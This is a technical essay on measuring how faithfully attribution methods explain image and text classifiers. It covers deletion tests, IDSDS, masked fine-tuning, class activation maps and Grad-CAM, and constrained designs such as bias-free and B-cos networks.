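The other obstacle to comparing scores is that networks differ in confidence. Suppose a network's logit for "dog" is 2 above that of the only other class, which makes the probability of "dog" 0.88. Deleting the top-ranked patch cuts the lead to 1 and the probability to 0.73. Doubling all the network's logits makes the leads 4 and 2, and the probabilities 0.98 and 0.88. The doubled network makes the same predictions, and gradient attributions rank the patches in the same order, but its deletion curve stays higher as long as "dog" is ahead. Its explanations therefore look less faithful, although only its confidence has changed.

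In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) show that this kind of difference can badly distort a comparison of language models. They used versions of BERT and RoBERTa, two closely related models, that had been trained to classify text. They ranked the tokens in each text with integrated gradients and masked them in that order until the predicted class changed. Fidelity is 1 minus the average fraction of tokens masked by then, expressed as a percentage. A text whose class never changes gets the worst possible score.

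| Texts | Classification score (F1), BERT / RoBERTa | Fidelity, BERT / RoBERTa | Class never changed, BERT / RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.0 / 92.0 | 49.1 / 45.5 | 35.0% / 35.5% |
| Wikipedia comments (toxic or not) | 90.3 / 90.7 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 9.0% / 86.0% |
| Civil Comments (toxic or not) | 83.6 / 83.0 | 10.3 / 5.0 | 88.0% / 94.0% |
| Tweets on climate change | 65.0 / 74.6 | 67.8 / 72.2 | 5.5% / 14.0% |

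BERT and RoBERTa classify the Wikipedia comments almost equally well, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. The last column accounts for most of the gap. About 91% of these comments are harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. RoBERTa kept most comments in their original class however many words were deleted. This behaviour is arguably sensible, but it lowers the fidelity score as if the explanation had failed.

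Individual texts show the same thing. In a film review that mentions "beautiful images and solemn words", masking the three top-ranked words lowered the probability of a positive review from 99.1% to 71.7%, but masking two more raised it to 94.8%. The attribution had found words that affected the prediction, but the explanation received the maximum penalty because the predicted class never changed.

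Crothers and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of masked and ordinary texts. In short reviews, masking just two important words moved a text well outside the region occupied by ordinary reviews. They cite earlier work in which copies of one architecture with different starting weights got very different scores, and in which untrained models scored well above random masking. They recommend using masking scores to compare explanations of a single model, and reject an earlier study's suggestion, based on such scores, that RoBERTa might be less interpretable than BERT.

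### The in-domain single-deletion score

Hesse and colleagues designed IDSDS to compare networks, and it addresses both obstacles. It deletes one patch of the input at a time, using a network trained to handle such deletions, and considers only the ranking of the effects, not their sizes.

The network first receives extra training in which half of the images have one randomly chosen patch replaced by zeros. The tester then takes each test image x_n with class t_n, deletes each of its 16 patches in turn, and records how far the logit for that class drops. A_{n,m} is the sum of the attributions inside patch m, and x_n^{(m)} is the image without that patch. The score is the average rank correlation r between the two lists:

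$$\mathrm{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\langle A_{n,m}\rangle_m,\ \langle f_{t_n}(x_n) - f_{t_n}(x_n^{(m)})\rangle_m\Big)$$

An example with four patches shows the calculation:

| Patch | Logit drop | Rank | Attribution sum | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

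$$r = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4\,(4^2 - 1)} = 0.8$$

Doubling all the logits would change the drops to 8, 2, 6 and 0 but leave the score at 0.8, so a network neither gains nor loses by being more confident. Unlike in ROAR, the deleted patches are random, so their positions reveal nothing about the class, and one retrained network can be used to test every attribution method.

The extra training changes the network a little. A ResNet-50's accuracy went from 76.1% to 76.9%, and its probability for the correct class moved by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, an older image classifier. The extra training also changed the ranking of some explanation methods. Grad-CAM scored 0.342 on single deletions without the training, ahead of 0.261 for the best version of integrated gradients. After the training, Grad-CAM fell to 0.236 and integrated gradients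 led with 0.255.

The best general methods get these low scores on an ordinary network. Networks designed for attribution score higher, up to 0.797 for BagNet-33. Differences between these scores are more trustworthy than differences between deletion curves, but they still need some care to interpret.

Deleting one patch at a time misses redundancy. If a network can recognise a dog from either ear, its output may not change when one ear is deleted, so both ears look unimportant. The score also ignores the size of the attributions, so sums of 500, 2, 1 and 0 in the example would again give 0.8. If deleting any single patch barely changes a network's output, the ranking of the drops may depend on tiny differences that are hard for any method to predict. A design that handles each patch separately avoids much of this, so its high score partly reflects how well its computation suits a single-patch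 test.

The IDSDS also depends partly on how a network expresses its predictions. Gairola and colleagues' two heads gave identical probabilities, but their logits differed by an amount that depends on the image. Deleting a patch can change that amount, so two networks with identical predictions could have different logit drops and different IDSDS scores.

### Making masked text familiar

Tests on text often have to remove many words, so training with only one word masked would not be enough. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) solves this with masked fine-tuning. The method leaves half of the texts in each training batch intact. For each of the others, it draws a masking rate at random between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the tokens. This trains the model on its normal task while teaching it to handle any pattern of masked tokens.

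In tests on 16 datasets with two sizes of RoBERTa, masked fine-tuning caused no loss of performance on ordinary text, although training took up to about twice as long and sometimes failed to converge on two artificial datasets. When every token was masked, conventionally trained models did worse than always guessing the most common class. Models with masked fine-tuning did as well as that guess, which is about the best possible without any text to read.

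Madsen and colleagues also tested statistically whether the masked texts were familiar to the model. They recorded the model's internal values on randomly masked validation texts, then checked whether texts masked according to an attribution produced improbably different values. With masked fine-tuning, these texts rarely did. This result supports the claim that the inputs are familiar but doesn't prove it, because the test can miss a real difference.

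The faithfulness test masks the top-ranked tokens in steps, recomputes the attribution after each step, and compares the model's performance with that under random masking. On film reviews, the area between the two performance curves was 12.2 percentage points for plain gradients and 31.8 for signed integrated gradients. Leaving out one token at a time reached 51.6, and searching for the order of deletions that hurts performance most reached 56.4. Signed input times gradient did worse than random masking, at −3.7.

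The two best methods delete words, as the test does, so their success was to be expected. They are still useful because their explanations correctly predict how removing words from the input changes the deployed model's output. The study can't show how much masked fine-tuning improved the explanations, because without it masked texts are unfamiliar to the model and the test isn't valid.

Training a model on masked inputs would not make every comparison between models valid. Such a model should still classify an empty Wikipedia comment as harmless, because most comments are, so masking a harmless comment would still rarely change its class.

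### An audit on wafer maps

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, compared faithfulness across architectures despite these problems. They trained four networks, three times each, to sort defect patterns on silicon wafers into nine classes. Each pixel in the wafer images marks a working chip, a defective chip or empty background. They paired each network with an explanation method that suits its structure.

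ViT-Tiny is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches that all exchange information through attention. Jia and colleagues explained it with attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights across the layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the final representation. They used Grad-CAM for the other three networks because those networks produce feature maps. Two are convolutional, and the third, Swin-Tiny, is a transformer that keeps a spatial grid. The evaluation used 594 images per network, 198 for each training run, and deleted pixels in 20 steps.

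The table gives the deletion scores, for which lower is better. The first column of numbers shows averages over three training runs, and the others come from one run per network.

| Network and explanation | Zeros | Zeros, random order | Zeros, RISE instead | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.211 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
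| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

The vision transformer would seem the most explainable network from the first column alone. It classified the wafers less accurately than the others, but it still led when Jia and colleagues kept only the 140 images that all four networks got right.

The other results rule out that conclusion. The same vision transformer scored 0.492 with Grad-CAM, about as bad as random deletion. With RISE, all four networks scored close to 0.1. The large gap in the first column therefore comes mainly from the explanation methods. RISE had an advantage because its random masks also set parts of the image to zero, but it had the same advantage on every network.

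Replacing pixels with a blurred version instead of zeros largely reversed the networks' ranking. ResNet18 came first, and the two transformers came last. Jia and colleagues suggest that attention rollout picks out small clusters of defects, which zeros erase completely and blurring partly preserves. They regard zeros as the natural choice for wafers because zero already represents background, but they concede that holes in the middle of a wafer can be unlike the training data. Their networks were not trained on images with deleted or blurred regions. In the IDSDS experiments, where networks were trained with each baseline, switching from zeros to blur barely changed the ranking of methods (a rank correlation of 0.96). Those experiments used photographs and single deletions, so the comparison only suggests that unfamiliar inputs were one cause of the reversal.

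In a smaller study on photographs of industrial products, the order changed again. ResNet18 with Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.413, and the vision transformer with attention rollout scored 0.770, now the worst of the four. With RISE, the networks' scores were no longer close, ranging from 0.656 to 0.938. The vision transformer's heatmaps overlapped best with the defects that people had marked, despite their poor deletion scores. The study used pretrained networks and a single training run, so it is weak evidence about why the order changed.

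Jia and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score describes a particular combination of network, explanation method and way of altering the input. If so, calling an architecture "more explainable" has no definite meaning unless the other two are specified. The claim is easier to defend if the advantage holds for many explanation methods. Hesse and colleagues, for example, count a design change as an improvement only when most of the methods they test score higher.

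For partly constrained networks, the cleanest experiment would change only the constraint. It would keep the explanation method, the layer explained and the baseline the same, and train both networks on inputs with deletions. Comparing a constrained network's built-in explanation with Grad-CAM on an ordinary network changes both the network and the explanation method. The result may help someone choose between the two combinations, but it doesn't show that the constraint made the unconstrained layers easier to explain.

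### Faithful to the model, but not necessarily to the world

Even a perfect score on all these tests would be evidence only about the network. Scientists often also want to draw conclusions about the world, such as which signs indicate a disease, from a medical classifier. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that accurate predictions and a faithful explanation can't justify such conclusions, however good both become.

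One of their examples is a set of networks that detected a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. The heatmaps highlighted, among other things, the markers that label the left or right side of the image. This was faithful, because swapping the markers between infected and healthy patients changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The infected and healthy images had come from different sources, so the markers helped predict infection. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The heatmaps did not distinguish the markers from signs of disease, and people could tell them apart only because they already knew something about X-rays.

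New test data exposed that shortcut, but some shortcuts might hold in every hospital researchers can reach. Oh and Jin argue that even without shortcuts, two models could give the correct output for every possible input, one by steps that match the real process and the other by different steps. Each could have a perfectly faithful explanation, but the two explanations would disagree about how the process works, and a scientist could not use accuracy or faithfulness to decide which to believe. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, which then needs support from theory or experiments on the process itself.

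They apply the same argument to constrained architectures. If designers force a diagnosis to pass through variables for signs of disease, a faithful explanation may well describe the real structure at that level. But the designers chose that structure based on what they already believed about the disease. In the unconstrained layers below them, the network can compute each variable by steps that resemble nothing in the patient's body.

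## What changes when only the classification head is constrained?

The smallest constraint restricts only the head, the layers that turn the backbone's features into logits. Many image classifiers already have a head constrained this way, because it needs far fewer weights than the heads of older networks. Some attribution methods are exact for such a head, whatever the backbone has learned.

### Class activation mapping

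Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, replaced the upper layers of three classifiers with average pooling and one linear layer, which cost 1–2 points of accuracy in most cases. Let A_p^f be the activation (the value) of feature map f at position p, and let v_{c,f} be the weight of that map for class c. Apart from a constant scale factor, the logit z_c is

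$$z_c = \sum_f v_{c,f} \Big(\sum_p A_p^f\Big) = \sum_p M_c(p), \qquad \text{where} \quad M_c(p) = \sum_f v_{c,f}\, A_p^f$$

The derivation only swaps the order of the two sums. M_c is the class activation map, and its values add up exactly to the logit. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" was brightest on the round upper part and the map for "palace" on the flat part below. Both maps come from the same features with different weights.

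Zhou and colleagues stretched each map to the size of the image and drew a box around the bright region. Although the network had learned only from class labels, its localisation error was 37.1%, compared with 34.2% for an older network that had also learned from hand-drawn boxes.

A head can influence the backbone if the two train together. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each feature map, so a network can raise the logit by detecting one distinctive part of an object. With average pooling, it can raise the logit further by responding to every part. When Zhou and colleagues compared the two on one network, classification accuracy was about the same. Average pooling reduced the localisation error, as expected, but only slightly, from 57.8% to 56.4%.

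### Why HiResCAM is exact and Grad-CAM is not

Without pooling, a fully connected layer can give every position in every feature map its own weight. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for any convolutional network that ends in one such layer. Let w_p^f be the weight of the activation A_p^f for the class, and b a constant. The logit is

$$s = b + \sum_f \sum_p w_p^f A_p^f$$

The derivative of s with respect to an activation is therefore just its weight. HiResCAM multiplies each derivative by its activation and adds the products over the feature maps:

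$$H_p = \sum_f w_p^f A_p^f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sum_p H_p = s - b$$

Setting all the features at position p to zero would lower the logit by exactly H_p. This is the earlier agreement condition with zero tolerance, applied to interventions on the last feature maps.

Grad-CAM replaces the separate weights w_p^f with their average over all positions. For example, if a feature map has two positions with activations (3, 1) and weights (1, −1), the logit is 3 − 1 = 2. HiResCAM gives (3, −1), which adds up to the logit. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 0 and gives (0, 0), a blank map for a positive logit. The averaging can also create false highlights. With the same activations and weights (1, 0), the second position has no effect on the logit, but Grad-CAM uses an average weight of 0.5 and gives (1.5, 0.5).

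Average pooling removes the problem because all positions in a feature map share one weight, which Grad-CAM's averaging leaves unchanged. Class activation mapping, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM therefore give the same map for such a head, up to a scale factor. Standard ResNets and DenseNets use this head, so Grad-CAM is exact for their last step. Most software then sets negative values to zero, which makes the map's sum wrong again. For example, (3, −1) sums to 2, but it becomes (3, 0), which sums to 3.

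Draelos and Carin trained two networks without average pooling to recognise 20 kinds of object. They measured each heatmap's error as its distance from the actual contributions of the positions. For Grad-CAM, the average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the network and the object. For HiResCAM it was 0, as the proof guarantees, because HiResCAM computes the actual contributions.

Grad-CAM, the less faithful method, did better on tests of localisation. Its maps overlapped slightly more with the outlines of the objects (31.8% against 29.1% on one network, 29.4% against 28.9% on the other). Crowd workers who compared the maps side by side judged Grad-CAM's more focused on the object for most classes. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM's averaging spreads the highlighted area beyond the positions the network used, and that the extra area often happens to cover more of the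 object.

The proof does not cover heads with several fully connected layers. The non-linear steps between those layers make the derivative depend on the input, so it no longer gives fixed weights. Draelos and Carin know of no gradient method with the same guarantee for every convolutional network.

### From feature-map positions to pixels

Even where the proof holds, it concerns positions in the last feature map, which may be only seven by seven. Stretching the map over the photograph assumes that a position's features describe the part of the image underneath it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this assumption "a huge leap of trust", though it describes the match as roughly right because convolutions preserve information about location. With a large receptive field, however, a feature in the top left corner may have a high value because of something in the bottom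 right of the image.

An experiment on bird photographs suggests that the assumption is useful but not safe. In *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, Setpal and Liu (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on photographs in which every waterbird was near water and every landbird was on land. After ordinary training, background positions accounted for 46% of the total magnitude of the map's values on test images. Accuracy fell from 98.7% to 41.7% when the test images showed birds in the opposite surroundings.

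Setpal and Liu then changed the training loss to penalise contributions from background positions. The background's share fell to 13%, and accuracy in the opposite surroundings rose to 73.3%. This suggests that positions in the feature map are related to places in the image, because otherwise the penalty would be unlikely to make the network less dependent on backgrounds.

The penalised network still reached 94.4% accuracy when the birds were in their usual surroundings, so changing the background lowered its accuracy by 21 points. The remaining 13% may explain some of this drop. Background information may also have entered the features at the bird's positions through their large receptive fields, in which case the map would attribute it to the bird. Knowing that the last step is exact doesn't help us distinguish these two explanations.

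### Two heads with the same probabilities

The proof has another limitation, which concerns what the map explains. HiResCAM explains a logit, but most classifiers report probabilities, which they compute from all the logits with the softmax function:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Adding the same number δ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by e^δ, so the probabilities stay the same. A designer can therefore change a head's weights, and so change the attributions, without changing any prediction.

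| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for class 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 3) |
| Weights for class 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 4) |
| Logits | 2 and 1 | 5 and 4 |
| Probability of class 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Contributions to the logit of class 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 3) |
| Contributions to the difference between the logits | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |

Head B adds the vector (0, 3) to the weights of both classes. For an image with features (a₁, a₂), this raises both logits by 3a₂. The difference between the logits, which determines the probability, stays the same, so the two heads agree on every image. But the second feature contributes nothing to the logit of class 1 under head A and contributes the most under head B. Neither single-logit attribution shows that the second feature counts against class 1.

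The effect on a localisation test can be large. Suppose the first feature comes from the correct cell of a grid pointing game and the second from another cell. Head A then scores 100% and head B scores 40%. The two heads that Gairola and colleagues built on one backbone differ in the same way as A and B, and they scored 65.7% and 11.9%.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, had already stated the problem more generally. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged but adds the gradient of g to each logit's gradient. Because g can be any function, a single logit's gradient can take any form. For pixel-deletion tests, they advise measuring probabilities or accuracy instead of logits. This avoids the effect of g but brings back the differences in confidence that distort comparisons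 between networks.

Ordinary training doesn't determine which of the equivalent heads a network gets. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p for the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the weights of class c is (p_c − t_c)a, where p_c is the predicted probability of class c, t_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and a is the feature vector. These gradients sum to zero over the classes because the probabilities and the targets both sum to 1. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the classes' weight vectors, which keeps its random initial value.

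A shift common to all the logits cancels out of the prediction but can still carry information about the image. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reports that changing an image's brightness shifted the logits of a classifier trained to resist small disturbances. An attribution for one of those logits could therefore partly reflect a brightness shift that doesn't affect the prediction.

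### Explaining the difference between classes

Attributing a difference between logits removes the common shift. Setpal and Liu do this with HiResCAM by subtracting the map of a competing class j from the map of class c. They show that adding any one map to all the classes leaves these differences unchanged, and that the differences determine the probability:

$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\sum_p (H_{c,p} - H_{j,p})\right)}$$

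In the example, the contributions (2, −1) sum to 1, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. Contributions of (0, 1) would give the same probability. Subtraction removes the part of the attribution that can't affect the prediction, but the probabilities alone still don't determine how the network divided the evidence.

The idea is older than this proof. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) shows an image of a zebra and an elephant for which layer-wise relevance propagation produced the same map for both classes, while a contrastive version marked only the relevant animal for each. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) recommends starting the backward pass from the softmax probability instead of the logit as a simple way to get contrastive explanations. *CAPE CAM as a Probabilistic Ensemble for Enhanced DNN Interpretation*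 (Chowdhury, 2024) changes the head itself so that the values of the image regions add up to the class probability.

A contrastive explanation requires choosing a class to compare against. With a thousand classes, each can be compared with 999 others, and the evidence for a husky over a malamute may be in a different part of the image from the evidence for a husky over a flute. Averaging over all the other classes gives a single map but hides these distinctions.

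Subtracting the average may change little in ordinary networks. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) reports that Grad-CAM can produce the same maps for a logit as for that logit minus the mean of the others. One possible reason is weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. Among heads with the same predictions, weight decay favours the one whose class weights average to zero, and for that head the subtraction only rescales the maps. The invariance means that logit attributions can be arbitrary, but how arbitrary they are in a given network has to be measured.

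### Retraining the head on a frozen backbone

Gairola and colleagues tested how much the head matters by keeping the backbone fixed and training different heads on it. Most of the backbones were ResNet-50s, either ordinary or built from B-cos layers, and the rest were vision transformers. Some backbones were trained on class labels. Others were trained on images without labels, using MoCov2, BYOL or DINO, or on matching images with captions, using CLIP. The head held less than 10% of the parameters.

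They first compared linear heads trained with softmax cross-entropy and with binary cross-entropy. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and turns each logit z into its own probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Adding the same constant to every logit therefore changes the loss. If class 1 is correct in the earlier example, softmax cross-entropy is 0.31 for both heads, but binary cross-entropy is 1.44 for head A and 4.02 for head B, because head B gives the wrong class a logit of 4. Training with binary cross-entropy therefore discourages head B. Each logit also determines the probability of its class, so an attribution for that logit explains something the prediction depends on.

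The two kinds of head had similar accuracy but very different localisation scores. The table gives scores on the grid pointing game with nine images per grid, so an evenly spread map would score about 11%.

| ResNet-50 backbone | Attribution method | Cross-entropy head | Binary cross-entropy head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, class labels | Relevance propagation | 9% | 32% |
| Ordinary, class labels | Integrated gradients | 14% | 28% |
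| Ordinary, class labels | Input times gradient | 10% | 18% |
| Ordinary, class labels | Grad-CAM | 16% | 42% |
| Ordinary, MoCov2 | Relevance propagation | 50% | 80% |
| Ordinary, BYOL | Relevance propagation | 48% | 66% |
| Ordinary, DINO | Relevance propagation | 52% | 92% |
| Ordinary, CLIP | Relevance propagation | 19% | 51% |
| B-cos, class labels | Built-in B-cos explanation | 15% | 87% |
| B-cos, class labels | Integrated gradients | 24% | 86% |

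Integrated gradients also improved on the other backbones, as did LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image. Grad-CAM and input times gradient improved consistently only on B-cos backbones, and their results were mixed on ordinary backbones trained without labels. Score-CAM, which weights each feature map by the effect of masking the image with it, gained 1.8 points with MoCov2 but 11.7 with DINO.

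On ordinary vision transformers, a relevance method designed for them gained between 4.4 and 15.7 points. Attention rollout gained between 0.4 and 4.8, which is odd because its standard form uses only the backbone's attention weights, which are the same for both heads. Gairola and colleagues built the grids separately for each model from the images it classified most confidently, so different test images may explain some of this gain. They could also explain gains of a few points for other methods, but probably not gains of 30 or 40 points.

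Gairola and colleagues hypothesize that the loss matters because softmax is shift invariant. Using two equivalent heads, they prove that a shift alone can produce gaps this large. The trained heads may not differ mainly by a shift, though, since the two losses can also lead a head to use different features. A direct test would be to take a head trained with cross-entropy, subtract the average weight vector from every class's weights, and measure how much of the gap closes. The predictions would stay the same, so any improvement would come from removing the shift. As related evidence, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Walter, 2025) reports that introducing competition between classes improved 18 attribution methods on seven architectures, by up to a factor of two, in tests that included the grid pointing game.

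### Deeper heads, with and without a constraint

A linear head may be too simple for a backbone that never learned the target classes, so Gairola and colleagues also trained heads with two or three layers, using ordinary layers in some and B-cos layers in others. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of constraining the head, because both kinds of head can have the same depth and use the same frozen backbone.

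Deeper heads raised accuracy whether they were ordinary or B-cos, but on ImageNet only the B-cos heads consistently raised localisation as well. With integrated gradients on ordinary backbones, replacing a linear head with three B-cos layers raised the grid localisation score from 69% to 83% for MoCov2, from 83% to 85% for BYOL and from 70% to 89% for DINO. Ordinary deeper heads often lowered the score. The contrast was weaker on two datasets whose images contain several labelled objects, because ordinary deeper heads also placed more of the attribution inside boxes around the objects.

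Grad-CAM was again an exception for some backbones and datasets. Gairola and colleagues point to its known weakness at earlier layers. The way Grad-CAM averages gradients across positions suggests a more specific reason. The heads in their study score each position of the feature map separately, then average the scores. A linear head has the same gradient at every position, so Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging. In a deeper head, the gradient varies with the features at each position, and averaging discards that variation.

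### Better localised, or more faithful?

Most of these gains are in localisation, which can rise without any gain in faithfulness. On an ordinary backbone with a linear head, Grad-CAM exactly describes the last step, from the final features to the logit, until it removes negative values. If its map spreads over several cells of a grid, features at those positions did raise the logit. A low localisation score therefore largely reflects the features the network uses, and a head that scores higher may rely on features more specific to the class. That could be a good reason to prefer the new head, but both maps would be equally faithful to their own networks.

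Gairola and colleagues also ran a deletion test, which bears more directly on faithfulness. They removed the pixels with the lowest attributions first, so the network's confidence should fall slowly if those pixels are unimportant. On B-cos backbones, heads trained with binary cross-entropy were more stable for most attribution methods, but cross-entropy heads did better for Grad-CAM. On ordinary backbones, only relevance propagation improved consistently, and the other methods gave mixed results. The grid and deletion results differ most clearly for integrated gradients, whose grid scores rose on every ordinary backbone but whose deletion results did not.

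The two losses can produce different levels of confidence, so even the favourable deletion results are hard to interpret without a random-order control for each head.

*Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) keeps the predictions unchanged by using two heads. The original softmax head stays frozen and chooses the class. A second head, trained on the same backbone with a sigmoid for each class, supplies the heatmap. Oh and Noh multiplied each image by its heatmap and measured how far the score of the predicted class fell. On photographs of cars with a VGG-16 backbone, the average drop for Grad-CAM shrank from 56.1% to 10.0%, but the drop for class activation mapping grew from 31.5% to 43.6%. Large heatmaps do well on this test, because a heatmap that is fully bright everywhere would leave the image unchanged and score a perfect 0%. Localisation on ImageNet improved in most comparisons, but Grad-CAM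 on a ResNet-50 became slightly worse.

The design also changes what the heatmap explains, because the second head's weights play no part in the prediction. The heatmap can describe the second head exactly and still misrepresent why the first head chose the class. The design would fail Gao and colleagues' criterion that the readable component must be part of the computation.

There is also an algebraic limit on what a new linear head can do for the explanation of a frozen backbone. Let R_j(p) be the attribution that a method gives pixel p for feature j of the backbone. For integrated gradients, relevance propagation and several other methods, Gairola and colleagues note that the attribution for a logit is a weighted sum of the attributions for the individual features:

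$$R_c(p) = \sum_j w_{c,j}\, R_j(p)$$

Retraining the head changes the weights w_{c,j}, but every R_j stays the same because the backbone is unchanged. If a method wrongly traces a feature to the sky when the backbone computed it from the bird, that error remains under any linear head. A new head can give the feature less weight, or errors in several features may happen to cancel. Tracing features to pixels more accurately requires a different attribution method or backbone.

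## What changes when the arithmetic inside the layers is constrained?

Some designers constrain the operations that use the backbone's weights but leave every weight trainable. The mildest version removes one term from each layer.

### Removing the bias terms

An ordinary layer adds a learned constant, the bias, to each weighted sum of its inputs before applying the ReLU. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves that without biases, input times gradient equals integrated gradients from a baseline of zero.

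The proof is short. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, because the sign stays the same. A weighted sum without a constant behaves in the same way, so the factor passes through every layer:

$$F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x)$$

Write ∂ᵢF for the derivative of F with respect to its i-th input. Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ and dividing by α shows that ∂ᵢF(αx) = ∂ᵢF(x). The gradient is therefore the same all along the straight line from zero to x, and averaging it changes nothing:

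$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i\int_0^1 \partial_i F(\alpha x)\, d\alpha = x_i\,\partial_i F(x)$$

The function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) has a bias of −1. At the input (1, 1), its output is 1 and its gradient is (1, 1), so input times gradient gives (1, 1), which sums to twice the output. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The gradient is zero for the first half of that line, so the method gives (0.5, 0.5), which sums to the output. Without the bias, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) outputs 2 and has the same gradient along the whole line, so both methods give (1, 1).

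Input times gradient therefore gains completeness, which it normally lacks, and integrated gradients needs one gradient evaluation instead of dozens or hundreds. The proof still holds with max pooling, average pooling and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. It fails with batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics from the training data, because at test time batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean and adds a learned constant.

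Removing biases also eliminates an earlier counterexample. The function g, which rose to 2 and then fell, needed a bias to change direction at x = 0.5. A ReLU network with one input and no biases can compute only a straight line for positive inputs, and integrated gradients describes a straight line correctly. With a second input, however, the bend can return. Suppose x₂ is always 1, as a pixel in a constant border might be. Then this function needs no bias and behaves exactly like g:

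$$F(x_1, x_2) = 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.5\,x_2)$$

At (1, 1) the output is 1, and both methods give −2 to x₁ and 3 to x₂. The negative score is right about small changes, since a slight increase in x₁ lowers the output. But it is wrong about deletion, because a score of −2 implies that setting x₁ to zero would raise the output by 2, when it actually lowers it from 1 to 0. The proof covers fading the whole image towards the baseline, usually a uniform image of average colour, but not deleting one part of the image.

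### What the ImageNet benchmark found

Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether bias-free networks have better explanations under deletion. In their 2024 benchmark, Hesse and colleagues changed one design choice at a time and measured IDSDS, the rank correlation between patch attributions and the effect of deleting each patch on its own.

| Change to the network | Effect on IDSDS |
|---|---|
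| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation | Higher for every method tested |
| The same network without its remaining biases | Higher again for almost every method |
| ResNets of 18, 50, 101 and 152 layers | Lower with each increase in depth |
| ResNet-50 with wider layers | Lower for almost every method |
| VGG-16 in place of ResNet-50 | Higher |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, in place of ResNet-50 | Lower |

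Experiments on VGG networks gave the same results for depth, batch normalisation and biases.

The first two rows come close to a controlled experiment, unlike the earlier comparisons. The explanation methods stayed the same, every network had learned to handle deleted patches, and only the arithmetic changed. The networks were still free to learn their own features, and post hoc methods described those features better with the arithmetic constrained. This is good evidence that a constraint can help explain the layers it leaves free to learn.

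It is less clear why the scores generally rise. The proof shows that input times gradient and integrated gradients must agree once all biases are removed. On the ordinary ResNet-50, they scored 0.070 and 0.196. But two methods can agree without either predicting the effect of deleting a patch, so the general rise has been observed but not proved. Hesse and colleagues suggest that removing batch normalisation helps either because it removes some biases or because normalisation itself does harm. Removing it also changes how the network trains, so the resulting network may have learned different features.

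It is hard to isolate the effect of any single design choice by comparing VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer, because these networks differ in depth, layer type and many other ways. More accurate networks also tended to have lower scores, regardless of which attribution method suited them best.

In the benchmark, attributions for a logit also scored higher than attributions for a probability with almost every method. This may be partly because the test compares attributions with drops in the logit.

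### B-cos layers

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replace the weighted sum itself. An ordinary unit with weights w outputs w·x, which equals the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit fixes the length of the weight vector at 1, written ŵ, and multiplies the result by an extra power of the cosine:

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat{w}\cdot x \times |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}$$

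The designer chooses B. With B = 1, the unit computes an ordinary weighted sum. With B = 2, an input of (3, 4) and a unit-length weight of (0, 1) give a weighted sum of 4. The input has length 5, so the cosine of the angle between them is 4/5 and the output is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. The largest possible output for this input is 5, which requires a weight pointing in the same direction, (0.6, 0.8). A weight at 60 degrees to the input gives 2.5 with B = 1 but only 1.25 with B = 2. The unit is non-linear whenever B exceeds 1, so a B-cos network can do without ReLUs.

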